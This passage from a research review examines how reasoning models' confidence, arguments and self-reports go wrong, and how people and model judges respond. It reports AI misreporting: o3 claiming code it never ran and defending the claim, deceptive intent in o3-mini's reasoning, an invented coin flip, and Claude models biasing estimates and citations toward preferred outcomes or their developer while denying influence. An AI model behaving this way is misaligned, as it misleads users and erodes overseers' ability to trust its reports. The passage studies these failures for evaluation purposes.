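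A model with a low ECE can still be highly confident in its wrong answers. Suppose thinking lets the same model get 95 of the 100 questions right, and it now reports 95% confidence in every answer. Its ECE falls to zero, but the average confidence of its wrong answers rises from about 81% to 95%. A reader also can't use confidence to tell which five answers are wrong, since it is the same for all 100. Measuring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones requires another metric, such as AUROC computed with confidence instead of agreement.

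### Answer probabilities after reasoning

The strongest evidence that reasoning inflates confidence comes from answer probabilities. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven ordinary language models the MMLU questions twice, once asking for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning first. After reasoning, all seven gave a higher average probability to the option they chose, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, because right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise.

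The ECE rose in five of the seven models, most in two small Llama models, where it rose from 0.11 to 0.28 and 0.29. It improved slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but reasoning also made the models more accurate, which can lower the ECE by itself. Fu and colleagues therefore looked at the questions on which a model chose the same option both times, so that its accuracy couldn't change. On those questions, the ECE rose in all seven models, though for GPT-4o only from 0.07 to 0.09.

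None of the seven was a reasoning model. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, including an ordinary and a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B. It measured how well answer probability ranks right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, the ordinary version scored 0.43 with 64% accuracy when it answered directly, and 0.22 with 70% accuracy when it reasoned first. The reasoning version scored 0.01 with 80% accuracy, so the ranking got worse as accuracy rose. The gap between the two versions was smaller on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level problems, where the ordinary version scored 0.45 and the reasoning version 0.36.

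Welch and colleagues call the cause *implicit answer conditioning*. A model computes the probability of its answer from all the preceding text, including its own chain of thought. Once the chain about the architect contains "1912 − 1874 = 38", the model gives 38 a probability near 1 even though the birth year is wrong, because the probability now measures how well the answer fits the chain.

To test this explanation, they masked every mention of the final answer in the chain and recalculated the probability of the same answer. On OK-VQA, whose questions combine an image with general knowledge, the ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model reached without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On MathVista, masking the answer helped much less, raising the score from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 without reasoning. This may be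 because the steps of a calculation imply the result even when it isn't stated.

In a more extreme test, the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B answered 200 MathVista problems several times in one conversation, with its earlier reasoning and answers still in context. After a single round, it assigned its answer a probability close to 1, which Welch and colleagues attribute to repetition rather than better accuracy. The same effect could explain why, in one of Althoubi's combinations of signals, a higher answer probability counted as evidence of an error when thinking was on.

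The length of the reasoning alone doesn't seem to inflate confidence. In Welch and colleagues' data, longer chains went with lower answer probabilities, presumably because models write more about questions that are hard for them.

### Stated confidence as thinking gets longer

Many developers don't expose answer probabilities, so users of commercial reasoning models often have to rely on the confidence a model states. Mei and colleagues asked four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. The models typically stated confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers. All four had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on benchmarks where they were more accurate, as one would expect if they stated high confidence regardless of the question. The link between accuracy and ECE was weakest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four.

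Mei and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised the two models' average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered their ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE got worse.

The most direct evidence about errors comes from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort. More thinking therefore made these models more confident in their wrong answers to the same questions, though only slightly in Claude's case. Their confidence in right answers may have risen as much or more, so this doesn't show that they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

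Asking a model to critique the reasoning can reverse the effect. Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws and rate the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made it worse for Claude. When the prompt didn't mention flaws and only asked the model to reason about its uncertainty, stated confidence tended to rise.

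Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a larger effect on a different measure. They asked models how much confidence experts had placed in each of 300 statements from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Gemini 2.5 Flash overrated the experts' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. In a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

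The experiment shows that thinking biased Gemini's answers in one direction, but a model that answers "high" where the experts chose "medium" has misjudged the state of the research and may be quite unsure of its answer. Accuracy also did not fall steadily as the thinking budget grew. On the climate statements, it was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, dropped to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Web search raised it to 88.3%, but the IPCC prints the experts' rating beside each statement, so the model may have found the answers online.

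### Evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six datasets. Each model solved a question, assessed its own certainty and chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure, including ECE and AUROC.

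Better accuracy can't explain all of this. On TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from the same base, had nearly equal accuracy (71.8% and 72.7%), but the ordinary model had an ECE of 0.129 and the reasoning model 0.042. The ordinary model gave 85% or 95% confidence for more than 80% of its answers, while the reasoning model used a wider range. The reasoning model's stated confidence was more realistic overall, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.782 compared with 0.769.

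Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off should be the cleanest test. The paper reports an expected calibration error of 0.063 with thinking and 0.207 without. However, its figures for Qwen3 with thinking are identical to those for another model, QwQ, on all six datasets, so one set may be a copying error.

To find the source of the improvement, Yoon and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short at various points and asked the models for an answer and a confidence level. In one example, confidence rose when the model verified its answer and fell when it considered another candidate. Calibration improved steadily along the chain in reasoning models but not in ordinary ones. Removing the passages in which the models explored alternatives or backtracked made calibration worse. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when given examples of this kind of reasoning.

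Long chains also improve calibration on tasks with several solutions. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every valid course timetable, or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target, and then to rate their confidence. They compared this rating with the share of solutions the model had found. Ordinary models that wrote short chains had expected calibration errors (ECEs) above 78 points. Reasoning models' ECEs were at least 18 points lower, and confidence tended to be lower when chains were longer.

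Even so, the open-weight reasoning models remained very overconfident, with ECEs above 56 points. Qwen3-8B with thinking on found only 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 77 points. A long chain of thought has an unusual advantage on tasks like these because each new solution proves that the earlier list was incomplete, while thinking longer about an architect's birth year provides no such proof.

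### Which tasks account for the conflict

Welch and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence on the same models and questions, so the effect of the measure can be separated from that of the task. For stated confidence, they asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes". The table, calculated from their published figures, shows how many of four ordinary models changed in each way when they reasoned before answering.

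| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy rose | ECE of answer probability worsened | ECE of stated confidence worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Maths with pictures | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| MMMU-Pro | Expert-level problems | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Naming breeds | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| OK-VQA | General knowledge | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Reasoning made answer probability less well calibrated in 13 of the 16 cases, whether or not the task called for reasoning. Its effect on stated confidence depended on the task. Calibration improved in all eight cases on maths and expert-level problems, and got worse in all four on general knowledge, where reasoning also lowered accuracy. Mei and colleagues' results on GPQA and SimpleQA differ in the same way. This may be because stated confidence stays high on every task, so calibration improves mainly where reasoning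 produces more right answers.

That explanation doesn't fit Yoon and colleagues' trivia results, where calibration improved with almost no gain in accuracy. Their models had to assess their own certainty as part of the task, which may have helped. They also compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, whereas Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. Both results could be true, just as GPT-5 hallucinated less with some reasoning than with none, but more when it reasoned for longer. The reasoning models in Yoon and colleagues' study were still overconfident on harder questions. On NonambigQA, a factual benchmark where they got about half the answers right, their ECE was between 0.20 and 0.29.

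An ECE calculated over all answers doesn't separately measure a model's confidence in its wrong ones, so the improvements that Yoon and Guan report don't rule out more confident errors. The increases of 2 and 7 points in Mei and colleagues' study are the closest to a direct measurement of stated confidence in errors, but they cover only the effect of longer thinking in two older models.

### Confidence as commitment

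If stated confidence follows correctness so loosely, it may reflect something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that it reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In his experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again, along with any chain of thought, and chose between showing the answer to a user and replacing it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted that decision with how well it predicted correctness:

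$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the rating predicted what the model would do better than it predicted whether the model was right. Across four reasoning models and four benchmarks, $\Delta$ was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of 0.16. The median for ordinary models was 0.13, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to create the link between confidence and commitment. Commitment is also related to truth, since the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every case.

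$\Delta$ could be positive even if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model that withholds every answer below a certain confidence will make decisions that closely match its ratings, however often the ratings are wrong. To rule this out in ordinary models, Kumaran removed the part of each rating explained by answer probability. The remainder still predicted the model's decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance).

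The check is less convincing for reasoning models because it uses answer probability as a proxy for the model's evidence. In these models, answer probability predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal argument that a model becomes more committed to its answer as its chain of reasoning gets longer. The model starts with one hypothesis, later tokens tend to support it, and stated confidence rises with the share of tokens that support it. The chance of being right stays the same because it depends only on the initial hypothesis.

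This argument assumes much of its conclusion. It supposes that the model never abandons its first hypothesis, which excludes the backtracking that Yoon and colleagues credit with improving calibration. Even without backtracking, confidence needn't rise, because the share of tokens supporting the hypothesis could stay at, say, 80% throughout the chain. The assumptions fit chains like the one in which gpt-oss-20b invented support for a date it had already chosen, but not chains in which the model revises its hypothesis.

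Real chains seem to include both sorts. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tracked how strongly models favoured their final answer at successive points in the chain. When a model took a shortcut, it usually reached high confidence early and spent the rest of the chain justifying the answer, whereas confidence rose more gradually when the reasoning was sound.

Commitment to an answer may also make a model both more confident in an error and more likely to repeat it. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce a confidence signal and examined 1,149 TriviaQA questions on which all 16 of its sampled answers were wrong. The signal was higher when more of the samples gave the same wrong answer. The correlation was modest, at 0.24, but differences in accuracy can't explain it, because every answer was wrong.

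### Whether hesitation helps a reader

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "I'm not sure" in their chains of thought, and this hesitation might help readers recognise errors. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to label the behaviour in 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, and ordinary models in 4% to 28%. Responses that expressed doubt were less accurate, by 13.9 percentage points on text questions and 16.1 on questions with images.

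Much of that difference may come from the difficulty of the questions. Nyandwi and colleagues also sampled eight responses to each of 250 maths problems from both versions of Qwen3-4B and compared responses to the same problem. Responses that expressed doubt were right about as often as those that didn't in the reasoning version, but 9 percentage points less often in the ordinary version. Doubt from the reasoning version may be a sign that a problem is hard, but it doesn't help a reader choose between two answers to that problem.

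Self-correction was a better sign of a correct answer. When the reasoning version revised an earlier step, it was right 27 percentage points more often than in its other responses to the same problem. Certainty that matched the quality of the reasoning was one of the strongest signs in the full text data. Responses with this match were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the responses, and an argument looks weaker to a judge who knows that its conclusion is false. A reader without the answer could not expect to tell right responses from wrong ones nearly as well.

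Token probabilities also drop when a model hesitates. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) examined 8,000 chains from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's confidence in its next token dropped sharply at words like "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens, and the pattern was the same in right and wrong chains. On MATH-500, wrong chains contained only slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in right chains.

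Mallappa also tested the score from *Deep Think with Confidence*, which is based on the least confident stretch of a reasoning chain. In this small model, the score mostly measured the chain's length. On MATH-500, preferring shorter chains separated right from wrong answers better than the score did (AUROC 0.715 against 0.585), and the score did no better than chance once Mallappa removed the effect of length.

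Reading the whole reasoning chain can make a weak model less reliable at checking answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged a set of answers to factual questions, and only 23.2% of the answers were correct. It accepted 57.8% of the set without seeing the reasoning, and still more when it could read the chain behind each answer.

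## How reasoning models argue for false claims

Readers are persuaded by a model's argument as well as by how sure it sounds. A bad argument can look good in several ways, and a check that exposes one kind of flaw may miss another.

In a *valid argument from a false premise*, every step follows but the starting point is wrong. One example is the architect's age, correctly worked out from a false birth year.

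*Selective use of true evidence* may involve no false statements. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for research papers that would help a user choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one. One paper, from 2001, argues that employees can make a dull role more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its responses when the offer came from Anthropic, the model's developer, but in only 15% when accepting the offer meant leaving Anthropic. A user can check that the paper exists, but can't tell from a single response that the model would probably have left it out if the companies had been swapped.

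*Fabricated evidence* is a source, observation or action that the model made up, such as the CV that gpt-oss-20b cited but could not consult. Readers can search for an invented publication and fail to find it, but they can't look up an invented private action, such as a calculation the model never ran.

In an *after-the-fact justification*, the model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Betley and colleagues asked models to pick at random between two weekend activities and gave them a tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second. Claude Opus 4.7 had earlier rated a climb of Mount Baldy at 73 out of 100 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. It read the time first and then chose a rule for turning the time into a pick. In one response, the rule was that an even number selected Mount Baldy. When that rule would have selected the nightclub, the model used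 a different rule that selected Mount Baldy.

In after-the-fact justification, the answer comes before the argument for it, which can happen alongside any of the other defects. Real chains also mix these defects. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* describes a chain in which Qwen3-8B tries to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The model places the song on the wrong album, then tells a consistent story that ends in a wrong name. The paper presents this as coherent reasoning from an early error, but the girl's name doesn't follow from the album, right or wrong, so the model must have made up the name separately.

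### Work the model never did

The best-known fabrications concern a model's own actions. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code. In 71 transcripts, the model claimed to have run code on a laptop. When questioned, it defended the claim. This differs from o3's wrong guesses on PersonQA because a reader has more reason to accept a number that supposedly came from a program.

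Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause. Some apply to any language model, such as a habit of going along with whatever the user seems to assume. Others concern the way OpenAI trains and runs its reasoning models. A reward for correct final answers gives no credit for admitting that a task is impossible. A model that could run code during training may act as if it still can. The software also deleted the chain of thought after each turn of the conversation, so a model asked to explain where a number came from had no record of how it had produced the number. It could either admit this or invent an explanation. If this last hypothesis is right, the model made up its defence of the laptop claim after the fact. Transluce couldn't settle the question because OpenAI doesn't show outsiders o3's full chains of thought.

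Halstead and Westover describe similar behaviour in the smaller o3-mini. They asked it for the result of a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. The model sometimes falsely claims to have done such work when the request is beyond its abilities. They note that with an ordinary model, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a wish to please or deliberate deception, but argue that o3-mini's chain of thought frequently shows intent to deceive. They mainly suspect deliberative alignment, which OpenAI describes as a method that lets models reason about the developer's safety policies before they respond to a risky request. They also list other hypotheses and experiments that could tell them apart.

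Models released in 2026 still invent actions, at least in small matters. In one of Betley and colleagues' random-choice tests, a model had to choose between a bear hunt and a sunset drive. The summary of its reasoning mentions practical concerns about the hunt and describes the choice as pseudorandom, but the model told the user that it had flipped a "fair mental coin", which landed tails. The researchers didn't count invented actions, so their results don't show whether such claims have become rarer since o3.

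### Questions that assume something false

Users often supply the false claim themselves. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims, some true, some false and a few mixed. Most came from a game in which players wrote tricky claims about Wikipedia articles, and the rest were about health and science.

The models received each claim in five versions. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the user in the neutral version asks whether this is true. In the second, the user has heard the claim and wants to know more. In the third, the user calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence. In the fourth, the user mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming the claim, and in the fifth, the user demands a comprehensive report that confirms it.

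Another model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it, or neutral. Its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators well (an F1 score of 0.93 on 397 responses, where 1 is perfect).

Reasoning raised overall accuracy in all six models, by 2 to 11 percentage points. With reasoning, the models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five versions. These failures include neutral responses as well as agreement. The table shows how often each model rejected a false claim in the mildest and the strongest version.

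| False claims rejected, reasoning off → on | Neutral question | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.7% → 78.8% | 15.5% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7% → 80.0% | 36.5% → 55.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.2% → 78.9% | 46.5% → 52.9% |
| GPT-5 mini (minimal → medium) | 79.2% → 79.2% | 54.3% → 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7% → 84.7% | 57.2% → 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% → 84.0% | 45.3% → 58.8% |

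The wording of the request had a much larger effect than reasoning on how often models rejected false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking rejected 84% of false claims when the user asked a neutral question and 59% when the user demanded a report. Sathyanathan and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't alter the underlying trend, but their figures suggest it helps slightly. In five of the six models, the rejection rate fell less from the neutral question to the demand with reasoning, though for Qwen3-32B the difference was under one percentage point. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rejected 73.6% of false claims without thinking and 68.1% with it when the user asked for help with an article.

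Some of the gain on false claims reflects a change in how readily a model accepts claims, whether true or false. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B rejected 12.5 points more of the false claims but accepted 7 points fewer of the true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, improved mostly on true claims, gaining 12.4 points on those and only 1.6 on false ones.

Reasoning also made the models give fewer neutral responses. Neutral is the right response to mixed claims, and on these gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 7.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 18.5% to 5.0%. The two Qwen models improved by about 2 points from a very low base. Sathyanathan and colleagues add that responses written with reasoning seemed more confident and persuasive, whether the claim was true or false, but they based this on reading the responses and did not measure it.

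To see how the arguments went wrong, the researchers read 240 responses in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-32B supported a false claim, along with their chains of thought. They drew 30 responses from each model for each of the four versions that presuppose the claim. In 57% of cases, the model expressed uncertainty in its chain of thought. In 82% of those, it made small factual errors while gathering support, and later steps built on them to reach a coherent, confident and wrong conclusion. This is the false-premise pattern, with the false premise appearing partway through the chain.

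In 43% of the failures, the model selected supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented them. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly all of them in response to requests for an article or a report. Those requests produced half of the sample, so the model fabricated evidence in roughly a quarter of its failures on them.

The 43% combines selective use of true facts with distortion of facts, so it doesn't show how common purely selective arguments are. The researchers also didn't examine failures from the same models with reasoning off, so the figures don't show that reasoning made these two open-weight models argue for false claims this way. Asking for an article that confirms a claim is also close to asking for advocacy. A model that complies may be following its instructions too readily while still having information that contradicts the claim.

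Sathyanathan and colleagues think that models treat agreement as what the user wants, and that training for a single correct answer pushes them to a firm conclusion even when the evidence is weak. They also point out that a wrong step in a maths problem often causes trouble later in the model's reasoning, which gives it a reason to go back, while an invented supporting fact causes no such trouble.

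### Stopping when the answer suits

A model can have a preference of its own about where an argument ends up. In Betley and colleagues' main experiment, models estimated odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt asked for the most accurate figure and mentioned a bet. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the user and a friend would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version swapped the two causes. The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates when the prompt didn't mention a bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. If $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both versions, the bias is

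$$\text{bias} = 2\,(p - 0.5).$$

The value was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates were on the good side. It was 0.16 for GPT-5.6.

In one example, the good cause would receive the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate stayed below 40 million. In its chain of thought, the model first said it would ignore this and give its honest best estimate. It then lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million, first by assuming slightly fewer giraffes and then fewer spots on each. It called the 48 million "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed", but its final answer was 36 million.

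Each step sounds like ordinary caution, but the bias shows in when the model stops. Betley and colleagues found that most models reasoned longer and tried more estimates when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold. People do something similar when they recheck only the bills that seem too high. Psychologists call this motivated stopping.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that every fresh estimate is unbiased and equally likely to fall on either side. The model stops as soon as it lands on the good side, and otherwise tries again, up to $n$ times in all. Then

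$$\Pr(\text{good side}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

which is 75% with two tries and 87.5% with three. So the final answer can be heavily biased even if every single estimate is honest. This model is invented, and it leaves out an important feature of real chains, which is that early estimates tend to stick.

The real figures fit a mixture of the two. Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort switched sides in 8% of cases when it started on the good side and in 48% when it started on the bad side. If early estimates merely stuck, they should stick about equally on both sides. Some of the gap may arise because the shorter chains often began far on the good side, where a small revision wouldn't cross the threshold. Stopping is also only part of the explanation, because the first estimates already leaned toward the good side, and in Claude Opus 4.7 the later ones drifted further in that direction.

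Motivated stopping also makes the length of a chain harder to interpret. In most of the models, longer chains went with less bias, but many were long because they started on the side of the inconvenient answer, and those were the most likely to end there. The correlation therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning reduces bias. Choosing the shortest of several chains helped to pick out right answers in Mallappa's maths experiment, but here it would tend to favour the convenient answer.

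Reasoning still seems to reduce the bias. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were less biased at maximum effort than at high effort, and the starting estimate can't explain the difference because the researchers chose the effort level. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias on the random choice of activities. The problem arises when the model itself decides that it has thought enough.

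The models differed in how openly they did this. Qwen3.6 often wrote in its chain of thought that it should aim for the good cause. The Claude models mostly insisted that they were ignoring the bet, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never admitted any influence in its unsummarised chains of thought. Betley and colleagues can't tell whether such a model is being dishonest or is unaware of what it is doing.

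The bet is artificial, and nobody knows the true number of giraffe spots, so the experiment measures bias rather than an error rate. Betley and colleagues also tried most of their tasks on Claude models first, which makes the comparison between developers unreliable. They found smaller effects in more ordinary questions. For instance, the Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company.

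### How readers respond to confident wording

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's step-by-step explanation and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers took sound explanations and added one flaw to most of them: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied the tone by replacing words such as "perhaps" with ones such as "definitely".

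Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone hardly affected their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system.

These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, in which 15.5% of participants also reported an error. The rate for flawed explanations alone averages about 58%, well above all three figures. So part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms, and the effect on real errors may be smaller than 10 points. But the effect was clearest for missing steps, so fewer false alarms don't explain the whole drop.

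Whether participants caught a flaw depended more on its type than on the tone. They caught 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details but only 39% of the omissions. Those who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system nearly as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Six models that Park and colleagues tested as checkers also did worse on omissions, catching 30% to 68% of them and 70% to 94% of the contradictions.

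This suggests that careful reading may not reveal selective evidence, since one-sided arguments also leave things out. The comparison is loose, though, because the omissions in the experiment were skipped steps in moral reasoning about pictures, and readers may have found some of them too obvious to need stating. The explanations were also written by GPT-4V, an older model that doesn't write long chains of thought. Nobody seems to have run the same test on factual errors from current reasoning models.

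### How model judges respond to an explanation

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 such judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer. They then changed only the text accompanying the answer, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote as a chain of thought, a plain justification or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

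| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. When an explanation was added, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. The explanation had to support the particular answer, since generic filler text had no such effect and an explanation for a different question made the judges much more suspicious.

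The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so it isn't obvious that they became worse at telling right from wrong. Cai and colleagues separated the two possibilities with signal detection theory. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers it rejects. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\bigr].$$

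The first quantity, $d'$, measures how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, and the second, $c$, measures how strict it is. Calculated from the averages in the table, $d'$ rises from 0.54 to 0.63 and $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.88 when a chain of thought is added. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated both quantities for each judge separately. The judges became more lenient, with $c$ falling by 0.39 to 0.45, while the small change in $d'$ could be chance.

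The judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. Accepting more wrong answers matters most when wrong answers are common or harmful. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On a set of easy questions that they answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

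Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often when they saw an explanation, by 2 to 11 points. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question before judging, helped on average, but the benefit varied widely. The instruction to be conservative raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point.

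*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* reports a more hopeful result for strong judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same 500 answers to factual questions that Qwen3-8B had readily accepted, most of which were wrong. It wrongly accepted 22.0% of the 500 when it saw only the answers, but 5.8% when it could also read the reasoning chains. The paper interprets this as a sign that strong judges use a chain to find errors.

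Claude may have become stricter without getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With the chains in view, it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. Its $d'$, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. The set contains only about 116 correct answers, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement, and the figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 look similar. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4%. Reading the chain made weak judges more lenient and strong ones stricter, but when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains, even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers.

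### What a written argument gives a checker

When a model argues for its answer, someone can test the claims in the argument one at a time. For example, Qwen3-8B answers 1958 when asked when Toyota first came to the United States, but its chain of thought mentions that some sources date the first import to 1957, which is the benchmark's answer. A checker who saw only "1958" would not know to look into the earlier date.

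Judges react to a chain's content to some extent, not just its fluency. When the researchers inserted true but irrelevant statements into a chain, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false statements increased the effect.

Marking a model's full proof can reveal errors that marking only its final answer would miss. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten reasoning models 200 proof problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the results. The models produced fully correct proofs for between 14% and 59.5% of the problems, although some of them did very well in competitions that score only the final number. Those rates are long out of date, but the paper's list of faults is still useful. It includes circular reasoning, which assumes the conclusion; hidden assumptions, such as differentiating a function that is only known to be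 continuous; and vague arguments that rest on the word "obviously". A marker can point to the line where each of these occurs. Human reviewers largely agreed with Gemini's verdicts on 240 proofs, and where they didn't, Gemini was usually too strict. Warning the models about specific faults and asking them to reflect did not solve the problem, so something other than the model that wrote a proof has to check it.

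The errors a checker finds also depend on its prompt. In Park and colleagues' study, models caught 31% of the omissions when told to look for errors in general and 79% when the prompt described the types of error. A prompt aimed at omissions raised this to 90%, but the models then also flagged half of the sound explanations.

Reading a model's written argument therefore helps most with catching false premises and fabrications. A reader can look up a birth year, search for a cited paper, or run the code that a model claims to have run. Selective citation and convenient stopping are harder to catch because they leave no false sentence to find. In the giraffe chain, the estimates move toward the threshold, which might make an attentive reader suspicious, but a single chain can't prove that the bet caused the movement. Betley and colleagues could establish this only by asking the same question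 hundreds of times with the incentive in each direction.

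## Detecting errors by sampling the same model again

Betley and colleagues exposed a bias by asking models the same question hundreds of times. Many automatic error detectors also ask repeatedly, though usually only ten or so times, and check for disagreement among the answers. They are based on the assumption that a model gives the same answer each time if it has learned a fact well, but guesses differently each time if it hasn't.

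### From repeated answers to a score

The best-known detector of this kind is *semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It draws several samples, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The grouping is necessary because one answer can come in many wordings. A language model compares the responses in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the samples, then semantic entropy, in the simple form that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, is

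$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

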